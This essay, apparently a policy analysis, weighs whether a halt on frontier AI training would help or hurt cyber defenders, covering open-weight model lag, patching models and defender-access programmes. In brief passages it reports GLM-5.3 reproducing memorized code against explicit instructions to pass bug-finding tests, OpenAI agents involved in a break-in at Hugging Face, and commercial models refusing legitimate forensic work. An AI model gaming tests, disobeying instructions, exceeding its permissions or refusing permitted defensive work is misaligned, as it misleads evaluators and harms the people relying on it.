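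A thief who copied a frontier model's parameters would have the model without having to train it, and could run it without the company's safeguards. If the company had held the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the thief would have a better tool than most defenders. A halt would give the thief more time to steal the model, but no newer model to steal afterwards. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, September 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended better information security at AI developers. A halt would make that more urgent, because the last models trained before it would remain the best targets for years.

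### How far open-weight models trail

Most criminals can neither train a frontier model nor steal one, so they depend on models that others rent out or publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well and counts the months between the two releases. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

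AISI based the new estimate on two Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks that ranged from novice to expert level. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

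AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did not match them. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. In ExploitBench, the test of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript component, it never took full control, while the best US models did so for 20 bugs on average.

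GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also show that GLM-5.3 is strong but still behind the newest US models at exploitation. Z.ai reports 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, it claims 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5.

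There is reason for some caution about the claimed parity in finding bugs. The testing company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorized training code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original code can notice a planted change without being good at finding new bugs. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization can distort comparisons in either direction. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

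In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch AI's combined index of security tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The index is probably a better guide to the lag than ExploitBench alone, and it gives little sign that the lag is still shrinking.

Open-weight models can be nearly as good as restricted ones at simpler attacks, and far cheaper. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report, describes two simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27. An attempt cost $2–3 with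 DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model.

Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were watching. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. But a six-month lag clearly matters more after a jump like this than when the best closed models have barely improved.

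### Would the followers catch up?

If the leading companies stopped training, their lead in capability could not grow. But the followers might take longer to close it, because they may depend on the leaders' work.

One form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain little about hacking. AISI and CAISI had to test the US models with such safeguards off to see their full abilities.

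If this explanation is right, a halt would slow the followers. They could keep copying existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy, so they would have to work out the most advanced hacking skills themselves.

Chinese developers may already be able to keep improving their models without distilling better ones, which they could do by scoring a model's hacking attempts and training it on the results. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, wrote in April that distilled models were no longer consistently inferior, and gave the security skills of GLM 5.1 as an example. GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence, because it wrote complete exploits only a month after Kimi K3 had failed to write any, and Z.ai attributes the model's skills to the company's own post-training.

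The followers would also need computing power, which a halt elsewhere would not give them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had access to advanced Nvidia chips despite US export controls. Withers had recommended in 2025 that the US agency enforcing those controls get more resources. Strict enforcement could delay the followers even if they had nothing left to learn from American companies, so they may need longer than a forecast of six or seven months to match the best models trained before the halt.

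### Who obeys the halt

If every country obeyed, open-weight models would stay about half a year behind the best closed ones. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities spread without safeguards. The halt would extend that time for as long as it lasted. Criminals could still build better harnesses for open-weight models, but defenders could do the same for the better closed models. Premise 4 would then be false for most attackers, although some would still get past the safeguards on commercial models or steal their parameters.

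If only US companies halted, defenders would keep this advantage until Chinese developers caught up. After that, the best models would be Chinese. Defenders could use them too if the developers published them. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial frontier models refused to help with the forensic analysis, so it ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

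A published model can help criminals sooner than defenders, because a criminal can try it the same day, while a bank first has to check that it is safe to use. Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular therefore advises organisations to test how well such models follow instructions before giving them wider access. Aspen Digital notes that by mid-July 2026 the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-source models, which could widen the gap. If the government combined such a ban with a halt by US companies, American defenders would have to make do with older models, while criminals would ignore the ban. Chinese developers might also stop publishing their models once they were ahead.

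The strong version of the argument is most convincing if a state promises to halt and then trains in secret. Nobody else would have its model, and the bugs that model found would stay unpatched, like the last three in the X-ray program. Withers reported in 2025 that China had dozens of state-backed programmes to find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, apparently inspired by DARPA's first contest. Some leading Chinese universities with ties to state-sponsored hackers were also researching AI for security. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous attack tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

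These reports show an interest in automated hacking, but they are not evidence of secret frontier training. A state with a secret model would also choose different targets from a criminal gang. Withers cites a US intelligence assessment that Chinese state hackers were gaining footholds in American infrastructure to disrupt it in a major crisis. Such a state would be a greater threat to a power company than to a dental practice.

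### Why good patching changes the answer

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading-edge organisations, which invest heavily in security and can respond quickly, from trailing-edge ones, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. It builds on a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. This helps attackers when investment is low, because defenders have probably not found the bugs that attackers find, but it helps defenders when investment is high, because software contains a limited number of bugs and defenders can find nearly all of them.

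Murphy and Stone object that this assumes defenders act on what they learn. A simplified calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find a share *d* and publish patches for all of those. An organisation installs a share *q* of the patches before anyone attacks. Then

*bugs usable against the organisation = 100 × a × (1 − q × d)*.

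Suppose that each side finds 50% of the bugs with today's models and would find 80% with better ones.

| Situation | Installs every patch in time | Installs 30% in time | Installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys the halt | 25 | 43 | 50 |
| No halt, so both sides improve | 16 | 61 | 80 |
| Only attackers improve | 40 | 68 | 80 |

The organisation that installs every patch does best without a halt, because its defenders find most of the bugs that attackers find. The organisation that is slow to patch is better off if everyone halts. If attackers evade the halt, they can use 68 bugs against the slow organisation, compared with 61 without a halt, and 40 against the organisation that installs every patch, compared with 16.

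The best-equipped defenders lose most from going without better models. The worst-equipped, who are slow to patch, are most exposed when attackers improve, but most of that exposure comes from progress attackers would make without a halt. The halt adds little to it, because these organisations would not have installed most of the extra patches that better models would have made possible.

The percentages are invented, and real bugs differ in how easy they are to find and how dangerous they are. The calculation also leaves out attacks based on published patches, which would further endanger organisations that are slow to patch, especially without a halt.

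### From software makers to trailing-edge organisations

Large software makers would lose the most new capability, because they can repair what a model finds. Thirteen large US firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, received Mythos Preview in April. According to a paper summary reproduced by Mediafax, they disclosed about 120% more flaws than would be expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. Their security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain in disclosures was only about 40%. That is probably the fairer comparison, though Anthropic chose the 13 firms and may have picked those best able to use the model. Missing even a 40% gain from one model would be a large loss, especially if a halt prevents several such upgrades.

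Security firms that rent models come next. They would have to look for their clients' weaknesses with old models, and could miss what an attacker with a newer model would find. But many of them sell a harness, which they could keep improving. Withers warned in 2025 that the best AI might become so expensive to run that defenders could not afford to check all their systems, while attackers could concentrate on one weak spot. Frontier models can still be expensive. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. But older levels of skill have become much cheaper. AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If running costs kept falling during a halt, security firms could check more of their clients' systems with the same models.

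Open-source maintainers, many of whom are already overloaded with bug reports, would lose less, mainly access to better patches. If attackers improved, most of the damage would fall on the people and companies that use the maintainers' software.

The loss to smaller states without their own models is harder to judge. They would lose access to better foreign models, but they cannot count on that access now. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A published model is more dependable because its developer cannot withdraw or change downloaded copies. If US companies halted alone, smaller states might therefore come to rely on published Chinese models. Their government networks would also be likely targets for a state with a secret model. Even governments with far more resources are under attack. The Jakarta Post's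 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

Hospitals and utilities mostly buy their software, so they benefit from a better model through their suppliers' patches. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fully resolve a vulnerability on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days, while attackers begin exploiting a newly disclosed vulnerability in less than a day on average. Many hospitals and utilities also lack staff who can judge a model's output. Aspen Digital warns that giving them AI tools without such staff would deliver "noise without signal", and recommends providing training and tested procedures along with the tools. Attackers can tolerate less reliable tools because failure does them less harm, as Withers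 points out, but a hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on a system that keeps patients alive.

Trailing-edge organisations would lose the least new capability, since many don't use what is already available. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

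Many of these businesses have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of extorting $20,000 from a dental practice. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so it loses money if it takes $3,000 of an expert's time. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the criminal can profitably attack every practice in the country. In 2025, Murphy and Stone predicted a surge in attacks for this reason, before Zhuo and colleagues made the same argument.

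Models that can do some of this work are already available, and Vals ran DeepSeek's for a few dollars per attempt. A halt would therefore not prevent the surge, although if everyone obeyed it, later models would not make the surge worse. Trailing-edge organisations are in danger with or without a halt, and they would gain more from installing existing patches than from anyone finding new bugs.

### Devices that nobody can patch

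Some devices will never get another patch, because the maker has gone out of business or ended support, or because nobody can update them without breaking the equipment they control. They correspond to the organisation in the table that installs no patches, which has 80 usable bugs whenever attackers improve, regardless of what defenders' models can do. Their owners therefore lose no repairs in a halt, and the halt protects them only if attackers obey it too.

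Owners of old systems have to rely on other measures. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI's test network contained no such systems, and Haigh noted that it may have been more secure than many real networks. A hospital that still needs an old scanner could keep it on a separate network with no internet connection. An attacker would then have to break in somewhere else before exploiting a bug in the scanner.

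## Calculating when a halt costs defenders more than it costs attackers

For defenders who can still patch their systems, the harm from a halt depends on how many bugs they have yet to fix, how quickly they install fixes, and when attackers get a better model. The calculation below illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

### A backlog and a deadline

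Suppose a company's software contains *B* unfixed bugs that today's models can find, and *A* more that only the next model can find. Attackers already have today's models, so the company fixes the *B* bugs first. It installs *r* fixes a month. A developer that did not halt builds a model as good as the next one, and attackers get it after *T* months.

Without a halt, the company has the next model from the start and can work through both groups of bugs. With a halt, it can fix only the *B* bugs. When attackers get their new model, the number of unfixed bugs is

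*without a halt: max(0, A + B − rT)*

*with a halt: A + max(0, B − rT)*

where "max(0, …)" means that the number can't fall below zero. The difference between the two is what the halt costs the company:

*cost = min(A, max(0, rT − B))*

The table uses *B* = 1,000, *A* = 500 and *T* = 12.

| Fixes installed per month | Unfixed without a halt | Unfixed with a halt | Cost of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
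| 50 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 150 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

At 50 fixes a month, the company spends the whole year on bugs that today's models can find, and the next model would only have made its list longer. Above 83 fixes a month, the company can finish those bugs before the year ends, so the halt starts to reduce the number it fixes. Above 125 a month, it could also have fixed all 500 bugs that the next model would have added, so the halt leaves it with 500 fewer fixes.

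Overloaded open-source projects belong in the first row. Judging by the rate of known patches to the bugs Anthropic reported, they would need about four years to clear their backlog, so by this calculation they would lose nothing from a shorter halt. Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in one month, is closer to the last row.

### When attackers would have got the next model anyway

The table makes the case against a halt look stronger than it is, because it assumes that only the company has the next model for a full year. Without a halt, attackers might get that model after only three months, through a general release or theft, and could use the *A* bugs from then on.

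At 100 fixes a month, the company needs ten months to clear the old backlog, so attackers can use all 500 *A* bugs from month 3 to month 10. The company then fixes these bugs over the next five months. If one bug open to attack for one month counts as one bug-month, the total is 3,500 bug-months up to month 10 and 1,250 after it, or 4,750 in all.

With a halt, attackers can't find the *A* bugs until month 12. If the company can use the outside developer's model too, it starts fixing them at once and finishes in month 17, for a total of 1,250. If it can't, all 500 stay open, and after nine and a half months the total passes the 4,750 it would have reached without a halt.

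| Fixes installed per month | Bug-months without a halt | Bug-months with a halt, if defenders also get the outside model | If they never get it, when the halt becomes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,000 | 6,500 | Month 34 |
| 100 | 4,750 | 1,250 | Month 21 |
| 150 | 2,670 | 830 | Month 17 |

These totals cover only the *A* bugs, because the company fixes the *B* bugs at the same speed in every case.

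So a halt can leave the company with more unfixed bugs at the end of the year and still reduce the harm, because for nine months attackers could not use the worst of them. The halt helps if attackers would otherwise have got the next model before the company cleared its old backlog. At 100 fixes a month, clearing it takes ten months, so the halt helps if defenders would have had the model to themselves for less than that. At 150 fixes a month, it takes under seven months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months on Epoch AI's index of security tests. A head start of that length would favour a halt for the slower two companies and make little difference either way for the fastest.

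All of this benefit comes from delaying attackers from month 3 to month 12. If foreign developers reached the same level on the same date with or without the halt, attackers would lose nothing, and only the losses in the first table would remain.

### Changing the assumptions

**A better model might speed up repairs.** Suppose the next model writes more reliable patches and raises the number of bugs the company fixes from 50 to 75 a month. After a year, the company would have 600 unfixed bugs without a halt and 900 with one. It would be behind in either case, but the halt would leave it with 300 more unfixed bugs, which is the most serious objection to the zero in the first table.

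But only patches that leave the software working should count towards *r*. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other's computers and defended their own for 15 minutes. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents succeeded in breaking in 28.3% of the time. When the defenders also had to keep their services fully available, their success rate fell to 23.9%, and the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and a 15-minute contest is a poor guide to a month of maintenance. Still, the result suggests that a model could write many more patches without raising *r* by nearly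 as much.

**The *A* bugs might be more dangerous.** If each one mattered as much as three ordinary bugs, the company would fix them first. Without a halt, at 50 fixes a month, it would end the year with 900 ordinary bugs. With a halt, it would have 400 ordinary bugs and 500 dangerous ones, equivalent to 1,900 ordinary bugs. The halt again leaves even a slow company worse off, provided the company would otherwise have had the model to itself for the year. With only three months of sole access, it could fix just 150 of the dangerous bugs before attackers began using the rest.

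**One bug may be enough.** According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), attackers need one successful path into an organisation, while defenders have to account for all of them. Suppose each unfixed bug has a 1% chance of giving an attacker a way in. With 300 bugs, the chance of at least one way in is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. With 500 it is 99%. The company that installs 100 fixes a month therefore loses little from the halt, since it would have been easy to break into anyway. The company that installs 150 goes from having no way in to almost certainly having one. Attacks often need several bugs in sequence, so the real chances are lower, but the loss still falls mainly on defenders who would otherwise have fixed nearly everything.

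**Programmers keep adding bugs.** If new code adds 20 bugs a month that today's models can find, the company that installs 100 fixes a month no longer clears its backlog within the year. It ends the year with 540 unfixed bugs with or without a halt, so the halt does it no harm, though the new bugs leave it worse off. But any new bugs that today's models can't find would pile up during a halt. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), AI-written code is generally full of vulnerabilities at present, but models that could reliably write secure code would give defenders an enormous advantage. A halt would also delay that advantage.

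**Bugs can move from *A* to *B*.** A better harness lets today's models find some of the *A* bugs. If they find half, *A* falls to 250 and *B* rises to 1,250. The company then loses no fixes to the halt if it fixes 100 bugs a month, and loses 250 if it fixes 150 a month, half as many as before. Attackers can build the same harness, so the company has to fix these bugs sooner.

**The outside developer might not share its model.** A state that trained in secret might also not report the bugs its model found. Geer (2017) notes that a country has less reason to report a bug in software it doesn't use. He suspects that more than half of each country's important software is unique to that country, but says nobody has the figures. In this case the last column of the bug-month table applies, and a long halt leaves defenders worse off at every repair speed.

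### When both sides improve equally

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a more elaborate model. In the model, new bugs appear at random, and defenders find each one after some delay and add it to a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers exploiting a bug draw in more attackers, so their number can snowball until the patch is ready.

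Three rates determine whether there is a limit to the average number of times attackers exploit a bug before defenders patch it: how quickly defenders discover bugs, the effective patching rate (the rate at which defenders can patch bugs minus the rate at which new ones appear), and attacker growth (the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave). The average is limited if attacker growth is slower than both discovery and effective patching. If attacker growth matches or exceeds either one, the average has no upper limit, because the rare bugs that stay open for a long time attract so many exploits, even though most bugs still attract few.

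Cosandal and colleagues then double the AI capabilities of both sides. The first and last rows of the table come from their example, and the middle two apply their formula to smaller improvements.

| Improvement on both sides | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Average exploits per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 34 |
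| 100% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |

Patching is slower than discovery at first. Doubling patching raises its effective rate sixfold because the number of new bugs stays the same. Discovery only doubles, so it becomes the bottleneck, and attackers overtake it. This fits the simpler calculation, in which lacking a better bug finder hurts defenders only once they can patch the bugs they already know about.

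With these numbers, a modest improvement in capabilities would nearly halve the exploits, but a large one would be disastrous. A halt that everyone obeyed would prevent both. A halt that attackers evaded would be much worse, because if their capabilities grew by 12.5% while defenders stood still, attacker growth would reach the effective patching rate and the average would have no limit.

Cosandal and colleagues chose the numbers to show how the balance can tip, rather than measuring them. The infinite average requires attackers to keep attracting more attackers while the bug stays open. In a second version of the model, interest in a bug fades and the average stays finite. Both versions treat a bug as closed once defenders have patched it, so we can learn little from them about users who install the patch months later.

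### When installation is the bottleneck

The model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimates the share of systems open to attack by multiplying the share that have not installed a patch by the chance that an exploit exists. It covers only the roughly one in five vulnerabilities that become public before a patch is ready. The share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

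If only one step were sped up, removing the wait for a patch would lower the peak by about 13%, while installing patches five times faster would lower it by about 25%. If attackers could write exploits instantly, 60% more systems would be open to attack on day 100. If AI made both patches and exploits instant, the increase would still be 30%, because installation would be no faster.

Equal progress in writing patches and exploits therefore helps attackers in this model, and a halt that stopped both would help defenders. But much of that progress has already happened, as the four-hour PaperCut attack showed, and a halt on training would not undo it. Lohn and Jackson's data on exploits also date from before AI agents could write them, but their assumption that half of systems have installed a patch after about 100 days is still close to the three months that Moody's reported in 2026.

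Lohn and Jackson also ask what kind of bug finder helps defenders. In their model, the number of new bugs that a searcher finds falls week by week:

*bugs found in week t = C / tᵏ*

*C* is the rate at which a searcher finds bugs at the start, and *k* measures how quickly that rate falls. In one study of a video program, a simple fuzzer started fast but slowed sharply, with *C* at about 85 and *k* at 3. Outside researchers in bug bounty programmes start slowly but keep finding bugs for longer, with *C* at about 6 and *k* at 0.4. With these values, the fuzzer would find about 43 bugs in total, nearly all of them in the first month, while the researchers would find nearly 100 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years.

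A bug-finding tool that works faster but soon runs out of bugs it can find helps defenders, because a software maker can run it before release and fix everything it finds. A more inventive tool keeps finding bugs in programs that people already use. Lohn and Jackson conclude that funders should aim for speed and be wary of inventiveness, which may do more harm than good.

The next frontier model would probably be more inventive as well as faster, since by definition it finds the *A* bugs that today's models miss. Their argument therefore supports a halt if attackers obey it, but is much weaker if attackers evade it, because the bugs are in the software whether or not defenders look for them. Lohn has since become more cautious about generalizing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) weighed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders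 do, and found the field too varied for a single answer on which side AI will help.

### When each side finds different bugs

The calculations so far assume that an attacker with a given model can use every bug it can find. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, instead assume that attackers and defenders each find a random selection of bugs, as did the earlier comparison of organisations that patch at different speeds. If every patch arrives in time and each side finds 20 of a program's 100 bugs, attackers can use, on average, 16 of the bugs they find. That number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, and falls to 16 when each finds 80. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until defenders find half of the bugs, and help defenders after that. The turning point stays at one half even if defenders always find twice as many bugs as attackers.

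A halt that both sides obeyed would therefore protect defenders who find few of their bugs and hurt those who were about to find most of them. Nobody knows which case applies to a typical program, because nobody can count its remaining bugs. The model also leaves out new bugs and, as Murphy and Stone object, assumes that defenders fix whatever they find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same bugs. A defender's fix sets attackers back only if they already knew about the bug or would have found it later. The rediscovery rate measures how often this happens.

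Most estimates of how often two parties find the same bug predate language models that could find bugs. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, the research institute RAND estimated that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of a private stockpile each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software and found that a second party independently discovered 15–20% of them within a year. The gap may come partly from what each study counted, since a private stockpile contains bugs that others have so far missed, while many people hunt for bugs in popular browsers and phones. The software's age also seems to matter. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which attackers' and defenders' finds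 overlap by 9% in young software and only 0.8% in mature products.

If rediscovery is this rare, bug hunting helps defenders less than it appears to, as Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005). According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, he claimed that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular bug that a defender finds. They note that RAND's study supports this claim but doesn't settle it.

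AI has probably raised the rate at which different people find the same bugs. In August, the developers of OpenSSH (2026) concluded from repeated discoveries of the same bugs in their own program that adversaries who don't report bugs can probably find them too. They gave no figures, and a few cases from one closely examined program can't establish a general rate. But Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find the same bugs more often than people working in their own ways do. In 2026, attackers and defenders often use the same few models.

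The company that installs 100 fixes a month has 200 more unfixed bugs after a halt. If attackers find 5.7% of those in the following year, they have about 11 extra bugs to use. If they find 20%, they have 40. A rate of 80% might be realistic if attackers search with the same model that defenders would have used, and it would give them 160. Defenders therefore lose more by stopping their search when AI makes it more similar to the attackers' search.

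When bugs are rarely rediscovered, published patches also become riskier for organisations that install them late. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post, predicts that AI bug hunting will favour defence in the long run but endanger these organisations in the meantime.

We can use the rediscovery rates to estimate roughly how long that might last. Suppose a clinic installs each patch three months late, and attackers exploit the bug for all of that time. At RAND's rate, the clinic would have to run the flawed program for about three years before its expected time at risk from an undiscovered bug reached three months. At 20% a year, it would take just over a year and a half. Over a shorter period, the clinic is safer if nobody looks for the bug. This comparison is pessimistic because attackers ignore most published bugs. The clinic can also change the result by installing its patches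 sooner.

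## Giving defenders access to models already trained

Many defenders don't yet use the best existing models, and a training halt need not stop them from starting. Suppose the X-ray program has nine serious bugs, and its maker hunts for them with an ordinary public model that finds four, while the best existing model would find six. With access to the better model, the maker could fix two more bugs without any new training, though three would stay hidden.

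One proposal for reducing the harm of a halt is to stop training but let vetted defenders keep or start using the strongest existing models. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article on the national security website Lawfare, calls the broader idea "differential access", meaning shaping who can use AI hacking tools so that defenders gain as much as possible over attackers. The article is not about a halt. The two leading American AI companies already run access programmes that a halt could leave in place.

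### How OpenAI vets defenders

Public models refuse many security requests because the developer can't tell whether an engineer or an attacker is asking. Under trusted access, the developer checks the user and then relaxes some of the refusals. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. The table shows OpenAI's terms at the end of November 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Models with relaxed refusals |
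|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and similar organisations | All of the above, newer models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. According to OpenAI, individuals must also have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device that stops a thief from signing in with a stolen password alone. Existing individual users had until 1 October to meet these requirements. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

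Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. The relaxed refusals are off by default. GPT-6 Cyber, a still stronger model, requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal declarations.

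The two levels differ greatly in what they unlock. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports OpenAI's own tests on requests involving advanced security tasks. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of the requests, compared with 2% under Daybreak Blue and 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with no special access. Researchers who work alone can normally get only Blue, so approval gains them almost nothing for this kind of work.

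Defenders may lose less in ordinary bug hunting. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at open-ended searches for vulnerabilities and at writing reports on them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. OpenAI attributed this to the specialised model's shorter, less detailed reports.

In late November, OpenAI began offering relaxed refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. Previously, only Red users could get them. A company could make many such changes during a halt, and each would give some defenders a better tool without training a new model.

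### Project Glasswing's members and terms

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members are based in more than 15 countries and include power, water and healthcare organisations.

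Anthropic selects members largely by how many people depend on their software. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. Anthropic also offers trusted security teams the tools it developed to help members find bugs faster, so some defenders can get them as well as the model.

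Members pay for any use beyond what a subsidy covers. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, costs less than half as much per token, but that defenders still need "a hefty wallet" as well as approval.

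Anthropic's $100 million in credits is too small to subsidise access far beyond the present members. Split equally, it would give 200 organisations $500,000 each. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and 200,000 recipients would get only $500 each. If a halt relied on wide access to make up for the missing models, somebody would have to pay far more for computing than Anthropic has promised.

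### Who is left out

Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms. The June expansion added other countries and industries, but the total of about 200 members is still a tiny share of the organisations that Anthropic thinks need access. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes a "rocky" expansion even within the US government, with problems at a cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate for access.

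Many hospitals and utilities lack the staff to use a strong model, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to promote access as well as decide who is trustworthy enough to have it. They argue that restricting a model gives defenders a head start, but that defenders waste it if nobody turns the model into something they can use.

They compare the task to the American programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines, and divide it into three parts. Governments would first choose whom to help, and could start with essential services such as water and energy, software that many industries share, or security and cloud companies that already serve thousands of customers. Developers, security firms and national laboratories would then build tools for those defenders and test them on digital copies of real control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside the organisations to install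 the tools.

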